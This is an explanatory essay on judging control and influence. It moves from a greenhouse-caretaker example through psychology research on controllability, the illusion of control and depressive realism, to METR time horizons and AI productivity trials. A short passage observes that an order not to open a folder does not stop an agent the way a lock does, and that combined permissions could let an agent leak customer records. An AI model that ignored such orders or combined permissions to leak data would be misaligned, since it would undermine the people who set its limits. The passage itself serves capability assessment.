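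The greenhouse gets a fresh tray each night, so last night's result doesn't affect tonight's. In most environments the present state does affect the next one, and both models should take it into account. Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, define a task as controllable when this quantity, called transfer entropy, is above zero:

H(S′|S) − H(S′|S, A)

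This is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′ for someone who already knows the present state S. For example, a weather forecaster's statements carry a lot of information about whether it will rain, but the forecaster doesn't control the rain. Past weather determines both the statements and the rain, so once we know the past weather, the statements tell us nothing more about whether it will rain.

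The comparison still fails for the caretaker that heats only in frost. If both models include the frost, the heater setting adds no information, because it follows from the frost, and the caretaker seems to have no control. If neither model includes the frost, the actor model predicts better only because the heater setting indicates frost. It would do so even if someone had disconnected the heater, since every tray would then die on "heated" nights and live on the others. So the agent still has to vary its action under the same conditions.

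Ligneul and colleagues used the idea to study how people judge control. Participants explored an abstract world with three states (a square, a circle and a triangle) and three coloured actions. A hidden rule made the next shape depend either on the action or only on the present shape, and the rule changed without warning. The researchers separated how predictable the world was from how controllable it was, which earlier experiments had tended to confuse. Occasionally, they asked participants which shape would follow one action, and then which would follow a different action from the same starting shape. Participants who gave different answers evidently thought the action mattered.

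A model that keeps both sets of predictions compares, after each step, the probabilities that the actor and the spectator gave to what happened. In the greenhouse, a heated tray that survives scores 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2, and one that dies scores 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. The average over the 20 nights is +0.08, and it would be zero if the heater made no difference to the predictions. In the experiment with 50 participants, this two-part model correctly predicted whether people would treat the world as controllable 72.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the actor model alone. The gain is modest, and it shows only that people behave as if they make this comparison. In a later experiment, people who had just received inescapable shocks needed more evidence before they treated the world as controllable, which the researchers connect with learned helplessness.

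### Choosing a test that can give an answer

An agent learns more from some tests than from others. *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability* (Raab, Foord and colleagues, 2022) describes a girl who earns dessert at home by behaving well. At a friend's house she also behaves well and gets dessert, but she can't tell whether her behavior earned it unless she occasionally behaves badly.

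In the experiment, 90 participants aged 8 to 25 flew between three islands with one of two pilots. One pilot chose the destination by the colour of the plane the participant picked, and the other followed a fixed route whatever the colour. On each trial, participants chose between two planes. One would go to the same island with either pilot, so only the other could show which pilot was flying. Older participants were better at picking the informative plane and judged control more accurately, while younger ones relied more on evidence from random exploration.

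The caretaker can use the same idea. On a mild night the tray survives whether or not the heater is on, so the caretaker learns nothing about the heater. Suppose it has a forecast and runs its test only on frosty nights, with the heater on for five and off for five. It should expect four trays to survive with heating and none without. With those results, the actor model leads the spectator by 4.2 nats after ten nights, twice its lead after 20 nights of coin tossing. Either test loses an average of four more trays than heating every night would. But the new test measures an effect of 0.8 on frosty nights only, so the caretaker must multiply by the 0.5 chance of frost to get its overall influence. That step assumes that the heater does nothing on mild nights, which would be wrong if it could overheat the seedlings.

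### One's own effect and somebody else's

Suppose the greenhouse's owner also runs the heater from her phone, and uses the same forecast as the caretaker to decide when. When the caretaker flips its switch on a frosty night, it will find the greenhouse warm in the morning even if the switch is dead.

If the caretaker decides by coin toss, its choices no longer follow the forecast, and a dead switch will soon show a ΔP of zero. But if the owner watches the switch and turns the heater on whenever the caretaker leaves it off, the caretaker's ΔP will also be zero, even though its switch works. That estimate of the caretaker's influence is correct as long as the owner keeps doing this, but it will be wrong when she goes on holiday.

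Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting*, tested how well people can tell who is in control. Each of 103 participants repeatedly chose between two options and believed that a partner in another room was doing the same, but the partner was a program. Both players received the same reward or loss, which depended on only one player's choice. For the player in control, the better option gave a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. Control switched between the players every 20 to 30 trials without notice.

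Participants named the right player 59.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They did use the right kind of evidence. They were more likely to name themselves when their own recent choices and results went together, and less likely when their partner's did. Kim and colleagues model this with Bayes' rule:

P(I am in control) = L₁p₁ / (L₁p₁ + L₂p₂)

Here L₁ is the probability of the result if the participant is in control, L₂ is its probability if the partner is, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the participant gave these two possibilities beforehand. Suppose the participant thinks both are equally likely and then receives a reward. If the participant's own choice would have produced it 80% of the time and the partner's choice 20%, the participant's probability of being in control rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If both choices would have produced it 80% of the time, it stays at 0.5. The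 participant can therefore learn who is in control only from trials on which the two choices have different probabilities of producing the result.

People can create such trials by failing on purpose. In an experiment that Spiering, Trier and colleagues (2025), in *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions*, report, participants played simple games alongside a fictitious partner. One was to press a button when a hidden rolling ball passed a target. They saw only a joint score:

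score = own performance × control + partner's performance × (1 − control)

Many participants sometimes played so badly that their performance counted as zero, for example by pressing while the ball was still visible. When they didn't know their level of control, they did this on 29% of trials in a brain scanner and 25% online. When they played alone and the score was unambiguous, the rates fell to 3.6% and 2.4%. They also reported afterwards that they had done it deliberately.

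A participant who fails on purpose removes their contribution to the joint score, so dividing the drop in that score by their usual performance gives their control. If someone who normally scores 60 fails on purpose and the joint score drops from 60 to 48, their control is 12/60, or 20%. Participants' estimates changed in line with this formula, and their errors shrank on the trials that followed. But the researchers found usable deliberate failures in only 36 of 69 online participants, compared with all 31 in the scanner, so the strategy may come less naturally outside a laboratory.

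Participants predicted the joint score better than they judged its causes. Someone who has a low opinion of their own ability and a high opinion of their partner's can predict the same score as someone who believes the reverse. A prediction of the total can therefore be accurate even when the beliefs behind it are wrong, as with the caretaker whose two errors cancelled.

### The illusion of control

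The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" in 1975. In her best-known experiment, she sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers, letting some choose their ticket and assigning tickets to the rest. When someone later asked to buy the ticket back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. All the tickets had the same chance of winning, so Langer concluded that choosing had made people feel more likely to win.

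That conclusion has not held up well. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, point out that people may ask more for a ticket they chose without believing it is more likely to win. They may like its picture, or they may ask more because they would regret selling a winner they had picked themselves.

They then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won a small bonus if a computer drew one of theirs. On a scale from 1 to 9, those who picked rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on average, and the others rated theirs at 5.45. In another, people could bet up to 50 cents on a single number, and both groups bet an average of 21 cents. Hiding the odds or using chocolates instead of lotteries didn't produce an effect either. Choosing made people feel more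 likely to get what they wanted mainly when it actually improved their chances.

The few exceptions seem to come from beliefs people held before they chose. Suppose 30 people in every 100 think the middle of three tickets is lucky. If people choose their own tickets, all 30 will take the middle one and rate their chances highly, but if an experimenter hands out tickets at random, only about ten of the 30 will get it. The choosers will seem more confident on average, even though choosing changed nobody's mind. The 30 people are still wrong about the lottery, but their mistake is thinking the middle ticket is lucky.

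Earlier attempts to reproduce Langer's result had also failed. A statistics blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried and failed four times to reproduce the lottery effect and a related finding.

Another of Langer's experiments has replicated better. She and Jane Roth asked students to predict 30 coin tosses and rigged the feedback so that everyone was right half the time. Students whose correct guesses came early remembered more successes, and expected to do better in future, than those whose correct guesses came later. In *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment online, with a plan registered in advance, and found the same effect, though it was smaller than they expected. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists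 a second attempt with mixed results. ΔP does not depend on the order of the results, so someone who counted all 30 equally would not make this error.

People also tend to overestimate their control when the result they want is common. In 1965, Herbert Jenkins and William Ward asked people to press buttons to make a light marked "Score" come on. Their estimates rose with how often the light came on, and depended little on how much control the buttons gave them. People who act more often also tend to give higher estimates.

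Both tendencies make sense if people judge mainly by the number of times they acted and got the result. Suppose trays survive on 70% of nights whatever the caretaker does. Over 100 nights, a caretaker that heats on 80 will see 56 heated trays survive, and one that heats on 20 will see 14. ΔP is zero in both cases, but the first caretaker sees four times as many apparent successes. It also has only 20 unheated nights that could correct the impression of control, while the second has 80.

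### Sadder but wiser?

In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported that depressed people are better at noticing when they lack control. Students could press a button or not, and then saw whether a light came on. When the button had no effect, students who weren't depressed overestimated their control, while mildly depressed students judged it more accurately. The idea became known as depressive realism.

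Later evidence for depressive realism is weak. *Depressive realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found an average difference of only 0.07 standard deviations in the predicted direction. Depressed and non-depressed people both had a positive bias. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) retested the original question in samples of 246 and 134 people. In the first, people with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control, and in the second, symptoms predicted no particular bias. InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* notes that people dispute whether this counts as a direct replication of the 1979 study. Even so, assessors should not rely on an effect that is this small on average and that disappears or reverses in new samples.

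The original task was also a weak test of realism, because someone who always answers "I have no control" is right whenever the button does nothing. Distinguishing realism from pessimism requires buttons that work. When Dykman and colleagues included them in 1989, they found that depressed people denied having control they did have.

Part of the difference may come from what people count as an occasion for acting. Rachel Msetfi and colleagues found that people who weren't depressed overestimated their control only when the pauses between trials were long. Suppose a light comes on after 10 of 20 presses, and also on 10 of 20 trials without a press, so ΔP is zero. Someone who treats 20 long pauses as further occasions with no press and no light will count 10 lights on 40 occasions without a press, which makes ΔP 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. An assessor and an agent can therefore both calculate correctly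 and get different values, so they need to agree on what counts as a trial before they compare estimates.

### Underestimated control

Most of these experiments gave people little or no control, where the only possible mistake is to claim too much. Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore tried a wider range in 2011. Collins, in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, a different post from the one quoting Kühberger, describes how participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen:

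| How often clicking worked | Average judgement |
|---|---|
| 0% | too high |
| 15% | too high |
| 85% | too low |
| 100% | about right |

Unlike the underestimates in Cramer's experiment, these don't depend on counting a blind pick as control, because people underestimated how often their action worked.

Gino has since been accused of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. In the Many Co-Authors project, her co-authors disclose who handled their data. Moore writes in the project's *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control* that Gino handled all the data files for this paper. He adds that a direct replication of one of its three studies largely reproduced the original results, so that study deserves more trust than the other two.

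### Can one explanation cover both errors?

The pattern in the table suggests that people don't have a special tendency to feel powerful. They may just be unsure, and give an answer somewhere between the evidence and a middling guess. Suppose someone gives 70% weight to the true figure and 30% to a guess of 50%:

estimate = 0.7 × truth + 0.3 × 0.5

A true 15% then becomes 25.5%, and a true 85% becomes 74.5%, so the same rule overestimates low control and underestimates high control. The rule may still be sensible, because if the evidence is noisy and most buttons in the person's experience work about half the time, pulling the estimate towards the middle reduces the average error.

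The same idea may explain part of the effect of frequent outcomes. Suppose 80% of trays survive whatever the caretaker does, and it heats on 15 nights out of 20. It sees 12 of 15 heated trays survive and 4 of 5 unheated ones. If it moves each rate towards the middle by adding one imaginary survivor and one imaginary death, it gets 13/17, or 0.76, with heating and 5/7, or 0.71, without. The estimate for unheated nights moves further because there are fewer of them, so heating appears to add about 0.05 to the survival rate. If survival were rare, the same adjustment would make heating look slightly harmful. People's illusions in button tasks are often much larger than this.

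Two results don't fit the rule. It predicts that people whose clicks always work should estimate their control at 85%, but they judged it about right. Perhaps an action that never fails leaves people in no doubt about their control, but that doesn't explain why an action that never works doesn't have the same effect.

The other difficulty is that people's errors depend on whether they like the result. Participants in Kim's experiment tended to overestimate their control after a reward and underestimate it after a loss. A pull towards the middle would not produce this difference, so people also seem to have a separate bias towards taking credit, at least when there is another player to blame.

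The economists Gossner and Steiner argue that such a bias could be the best response to limited attention. In their model, a decision-maker inevitably loses some information before deciding, and under certain conditions the best way to perceive the world includes an illusion of control. In the greenhouse example, wrongly dismissing the heater can mean losing far more trays than trusting it too much.

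The evidence on whether the bias helps people is mixed. In Kim's experiment, people with a stronger tendency to claim control after rewards more often claimed control when their partner had it (a correlation of 0.39). They also made somewhat better choices late in the periods when they had control (0.26). But Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues found that the bias went with worse performance among traders in London investment banks. The traders pressed keys that they thought might raise a line on a graph, though the keys did nothing. Those who claimed the most success scored worse on analysis and risk management, and earned less. Both results are correlations, so neither shows that the bias caused the difference in performance.

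A pull towards the middle therefore plausibly explains much of the pattern, and assessors should probably expect it by default. It can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the effect of winning and losing.

### What reduces the errors

Most of the errors shrink when the agent sometimes does nothing. A caretaker that heats every night can't fill in the bottom row of the table, however good its memory or reasoning. Leaving the heater off on randomly chosen nights fills that row and also removes the confounding. If failures would do serious harm, the agent can run the test where a mistake does less damage, such as on a tray of spare seedlings, as long as they respond to frost in the same way.

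Recording every trial and calculating ΔP from the counts also helps. The calculation gives early successes no extra weight, and a common outcome doesn't by itself raise ΔP. An assessor should decide how many trials to run and what counts as a trial before starting, or they may be tempted to stop after a run of successes. When another agent affects the outcome, the assessor should record that agent's actions too.

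Telling people or AI agents to be less confident is a poor remedy. Someone who follows the rule above already reports a true 85% as 74.5%, and lowering that answer makes it less accurate. If an assessor has tested the agent on tasks with known levels of control and found that its answers follow the rule, the right correction is to reverse the rule by subtracting 0.15 and dividing by 0.7, which turns 74.5% back into 85% and 25.5% back into 15%. These two figures come from an invented example, so the assessor has to measure the actual values for each agent and each kind of task.

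## Working out what a tool or a skill adds

An estimate of an agent's control applies only to the tools and skills the agent had when the assessor made it. A caretaker that gets a generator tonight may be able to do more tomorrow than an assessor would expect from its record. To find out how much more, the assessor estimates the caretaker's control with and without the generator and compares the two.

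### Comparing like with like

Both calculations must use the same outcome, horizon and environment. Suppose the owner buys a generator that keeps the heater running through power cuts, so that all the heated trays survive. Without it, 90% would survive in winter. In spring 98% would, because only one night in ten is frosty and the power still fails on a fifth of frosty nights. The generator therefore adds 0.1 in winter and 0.02 in spring. If she compared survival in winter without the generator to survival in spring with it, she would get 0.1 for spring, because she would be counting the milder weather as part of the generator's effect.

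If the assessor doesn't know these probabilities, they can toss a coin each dusk to decide whether the generator is available. The caretaker should still decide whether to run it, because a caretaker may use a new tool badly or forget about it, and the assessor has to count those nights too to find out what the tool adds in practice.

The assessor should also record the highest and lowest probabilities separately, because a change may affect only one of them. The generator raises the highest probability of survival the caretaker can bring about from 0.9 to 1.0, but the lowest stays at 0.5 because the generator can't make a mild night cold. The caretaker's influence therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

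### Five kinds of gain

It helps to sort gains by how they work:

- A skill makes an agent better at an action it already has.
- A tool gives it new actions.
- A permission lets it take actions that someone had ruled out.
- A resource, such as fuel, lets it act more often or for longer.
- Information lets it choose different actions in different circumstances.

The table gives the caretaker's best chance of survival on one night before and after each kind of gain. The lowest chance is always 0.5, because the caretaker can leave the heater off.

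| Change | Kind | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with a burner it lights only half the time | Skill | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| A generator for power cuts | Tool | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| The key to a heater the owner keeps locked | Permission | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Fuel for every night instead of one night in three | Resource | 0.63 | 0.9 |
| A frost forecast | Information | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Of these, only the generator makes survival ensurable, because the seedlings then live in every outcome in the row "heat, and start the generator if the power fails". The generator also raises the caretaker's empowerment over survival (the most information the caretaker's actions can carry into that result) from about 0.148 to 0.322 bits.

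The forecast adds nothing in the table because the table covers only survival. Suppose the owner wants the seedlings to survive without fuel being wasted on heating on a mild night. Without a forecast, always heating achieves this only on frosty nights with power, with probability 0.4, and never heating achieves it only on mild nights, with probability 0.5. With the forecast, the caretaker can heat only on frosty nights and achieve it with probability 0.9. It could also heat only on mild nights and never achieve it, so its influence over this outcome rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

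Empowerment does not show this difference between the two gains. The forecast raises empowerment over survival to 0.309 bits, almost as much as the generator does, without saving any more trays.

A lock stops the caretaker from using the heater, but an order to leave it alone does not, so permissions need two calculations. Under the order alone, the best chance of survival is 0.5 if the caretaker obeys and 0.9 if it doesn't. The same applies to an AI agent told not to open a folder that its account can open. An assessor should ignore the instruction when working out what the agent could do, but needs evidence about whether the agent follows instructions to predict what it will do.

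The kinds of gain also differ in how an agent loses them. An owner can withdraw a permission in a minute but can't take back a skill. Fuel runs out, and a forecast for tonight is useless tomorrow. An assessor who records only the total gain won't know how long it is likely to last.

### Why gains don't add up

Suppose a second greenhouse has no heater and no electricity. An electric heater or a generator is useless there on its own, but together they raise the best chance of survival from 0.5 to 1.0. An assessor who tests each tool separately will find that neither adds anything, and will be wrong by 0.5 if they conclude that the pair adds nothing.

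Tools can also duplicate each other. In the original greenhouse, the generator and the battery we considered earlier each raise survival to 1.0, and together they still raise it only to 1.0. We can measure both effects with one formula:

interaction = both − first alone − second alone + neither

For the heater and generator in the second greenhouse, this is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. For the battery and generator in the first, it is 1.0 − 1.0 − 1.0 + 0.9 = −0.1. A positive figure means the two tools together add more than the sum of what each adds alone, and a negative figure means they add less.

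The same thing happens between kinds. Suppose the caretaker has fuel for only ten nights in thirty. If it heats on ten random nights, an average of 19 trays survive. If it has a forecast and keeps the fuel for frosty nights, about 23 survive. The forecast adds about four trays when fuel is scarce but none when fuel is plentiful.

What a tool adds can also depend on the agent's body. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) simulated three agents in a small world of earth blocks. All three could pick up blocks and put them down, and chose whichever action seemed to lead to the most empowerment. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and built staircases from the blocks it dug up. An agent that could fly treated the blocks as obstacles and destroyed many of them. An agent that could do neither usually stayed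 where it was, because it could not climb out of a hole.

That last agent also shows how a measure can exaggerate a gain. The simulation counted every place the agent could reach within 15 steps, including the bottoms of holes it could dig but never leave. Salge and his co-authors mention a stricter measure that counts only states the agent can return from. An assessor should use something like it when the effects of a new ability are irreversible, since using the ability once may leave the agent with fewer options.

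Ten tools make 1,024 possible combinations, usually too many to test. It takes far fewer tests to add each tool separately to the bare kit and then remove each separately from the full kit. In the second greenhouse, only the removal test shows that the heater and generator matter. With the battery and generator, removing either one makes no difference, and only the addition test shows that each is useful. Either test can miss some combinations, so the assessor should also try any pair with an obvious joint use. For example, an agent with permission to read customer records and send email can leak the records, though each permission may look harmless alone.

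To divide the credit for a joint gain, we can average what each tool adds over the two orders in which they might arrive, which gives the heater and the generator 0.25 each. But someone deciding what to buy needs to know what the next tool would add to those they already have. For an owner who has the heater, the generator adds the full 0.5.

### How more options can lead to less control

In theory, an extra option can't reduce what an agent can ensure. If one row of a frame lies entirely inside an outcome, it still does after we add another row. The agent's best chance of any outcome can't fall either, because the agent can ignore the new option. For the same reason, its lowest chance can't rise, so its influence can't fall.

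This holds only if the old rows really stay the same. If a generator can leak fuel onto the seedlings even when nobody uses it, buying one changes the results of every option. The argument also assumes an ideal agent, which always finds its best option and carries it out. Real agents can lose control in several ways:

- **Misuse.** Suppose the caretaker runs the generator every night, and one time in five puts it where the fumes kill the seedlings. Survival falls from 0.9 to 0.8. If it started the generator only when the power failed on a frosty night, the same clumsy caretaker would save 98% of trays.
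- **Poor selection.** Suppose someone installs nine unlabelled switches that do nothing next to the heater switch. A caretaker that tries one switch at random each night will find the heater one time in ten, and survival falls from 0.9 to 0.54.
- **Dependence.** Suppose the caretaker stops heating every night and follows a forecast. If the forecast service fails on one night in ten and shows "mild" by default, survival falls to 0.86.

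Other agents may also react to an agent's new tool or skill. Suppose the owner gives the caretaker a bank account for emergency repairs. A thief who previously had no reason to lock the greenhouse now does so and demands a ransom. What the caretaker can guarantee hasn't changed, because a guarantee has to hold whatever other people do, and the thief could always have locked the greenhouse. But the thief is now more likely to do it. An assessor who uses probabilities therefore has to consider how other people will respond to the new tool or skill, while one who uses guarantees only has to consider whether it gives those people new options.

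### When one agent's gain is another's loss

If someone else does get new options, an agent can lose guarantees without losing any abilities of its own. Suppose the caretaker's switch is the only way to control the heater. It can ensure that the heater runs and ensure that it stays off. The owner then installs a phone app that can override the switch:

| | Owner does nothing | Owner overrides to "on" | Owner overrides to "off" |
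|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on | heater runs | heater runs | heater stays off |
| Switch off | heater stays off | heater runs | heater stays off |

Before the app existed, the table had only its first column. The caretaker still has the same two rows, but each now contains both results, so it can't ensure either one. The owner can ensure either result, because the second column contains only one of them and the third contains only the other. For an agent that chooses the row, extra rows can only add to what it can ensure, and extra columns can only reduce it.

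More trays may still survive than before, if the owner uses the app only when the caretaker forgets to heat. The caretaker has lost a guarantee, and whether that matters depends on what the owner wants and how carefully she uses the app.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, measure this kind of loss in bits. They treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state, and other agents' actions as interference. For a single quantity, such as the angle of a pendulum, their formula reduces to

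empowerment = ½ log₂(1 + signal / (noise + interference))

Suppose an agent's signal has strength 15 and the noise has strength 1. With no interference, the agent's empowerment is ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits. If a neighbour becomes strong enough to add interference of 4, the agent's empowerment falls to ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit, although its own signal strength hasn't changed.

Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums with an elastic cord between their tips. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum and tried to increase its own empowerment. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright, stay there and hold the weaker one down. When the agents had similar strength, both could get upright, though each usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent.

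In the next simulation, one agent tried to increase the other's empowerment. The stronger this helper was, the less strength the other agent needed to get upright. So one agent's gain in strength may reduce or increase another's control, depending on how the first agent uses it. These are simulations of simple machines, and the formula treats the other agent's actions as random, so it doesn't give the worst case against a deliberate opponent.

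An agent's changes to its surroundings can have the same mixed effects. In the block world, Salge and colleagues found that worlds rebuilt by the climbing and flying agents usually gave agents with different bodies less empowerment, but another climber could use a staircase right after arriving.

### METR's time horizon

With AI systems, assessors can rarely list the rows and columns, so they usually test the system on a set of tasks. The best-known summary of such tests is the time horizon, which the non-profit evaluator METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI agent's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the agent should have a 50% chance of completing. So far, "horizon" has meant the time an agent is given, but METR's figure describes how hard a task is. An agent with a two-hour time horizon may need only minutes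 for a task that takes a human expert two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks, it relies on estimates.
2. It gives the AI model tools and a program that manages its actions, then runs the agent six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the probability of success from the human time.
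4. The 50% time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the point where it crosses 80%.

The second step matters here because the result describes a model together with the tools METR chose for it. The same model with worse tools could have a shorter time horizon.

The figures have risen quickly but become less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May 2026, METR added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

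*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update, which has much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a report in The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

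An agent that succeeds at a task half the time is not very reliable. If a project needs ten tasks in a row to succeed, and each has an independent 50% chance, the project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If each task has an 80% chance, the project succeeds about once in nine attempts.

The 80% time horizon is much shorter than the 50% one, and the gap depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. An agent with even odds on 12-hour tasks would then have odds of 2 to 1 on six-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on three-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

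A 50% time horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at any particular task of that length. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wants to know whether the agent can do a particular job would learn more from running it on that job several times than from its time horizon.

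Multiplying a time horizon by ten doesn't always represent the same improvement either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

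### Why a time horizon isn't a measure of control

A time horizon summarises success rates on a chosen set of tasks, so it is closer to Shepherd's degree of control than to influence. As with darts, the lack of subtraction hardly matters, but the choice of tasks matters much more. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons for economically valuable work in general to vary by several orders of magnitude.

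The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences: a computer can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, few require the agent to economise on a limited resource, and very few are punishing. Other agents and limited resources reduced the caretaker's control in the examples above. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. This seems too strong, because completing longer software tasks is a real ability and some jobs consist largely of such tasks. But his objection shows why we shouldn't read a time horizon as the probability of achieving something outside the test.

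In its November update, METR tested models on some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Companies' records of their own work provide another comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished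 models.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of task AI can do in practice. AI completed less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in one set and about half of the week-long tasks in the other, which is a large difference. But the two sets also differ in content and scoring, so we can't use this difference to work out how much a time horizon exaggerates. The OpenAI figures also at least doubled in seven months, so any fixed correction would be unreliable.

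Even a perfect test of task success wouldn't measure an agent's permissions. An agent that can write excellent software has no control over a company's payroll if it can't reach the payroll system, while a much weaker agent with the password may have a great deal of control.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Testing an AI system alone doesn't show what it adds when a person uses it. METR measured this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

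Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had shortened them by 20%.

Since the developers were free to ignore the tools, an ideal developer could not have been slower with AI allowed. If the estimate is right, the slowdown came from using AI on tasks where it didn't save time. The developers kept using it because they wrongly believed it made them faster. Experience did little to correct this belief, perhaps because they did each task only once and couldn't compare how long it took with and without AI. The interval comes close to zero, though, and the trial covered only a few experts working on familiar projects with early-2025 tools.

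METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026). AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and 4% for new developers (15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to task time in either group.

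METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and AI would probably have saved the most time on those tasks. One developer completed none of the tasks that the trial required them to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't easily tell how long each task took. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

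Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains that people were citing the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR doesn't claim this, but it thinks developers were probably getting more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025.

The follow-up also gives some evidence of dependence. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This suggests that the developers had come to dislike working without AI, but it doesn't show that they had become worse at it. To find out, someone would have to test their unaided work before and after a long period of using the tools.

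Developers may have had some idea of where AI would help while being wrong about how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, and 12% on the tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

### From faster steps to finished results

A tool can speed up one step of a job much more than it speeds up the whole job. Suppose coding takes 60% of a researcher's time, and a tool makes it eight times as fast. Coding now takes 7.5% of the original time and the other work still takes 40%, so the whole job becomes only about 2.1 times as fast.

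Figures for what a tool adds can differ widely. The AI company Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. He calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone made each researcher more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

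METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. But benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the employees' answers as very weak evidence because the employees had put little effort into them, and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. Anthropic also removed most of what METR considered its best evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

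The gap appears outside AI companies too. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. An assessor would find a large gain by measuring lines of code and almost none by measuring how many people used the software. Both measurements may be correct, but the second is the relevant one if the agent's purpose is to produce software that people use.

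Work with physical materials has bottlenecks that advice may not remove. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone for a series of tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference of about one person.

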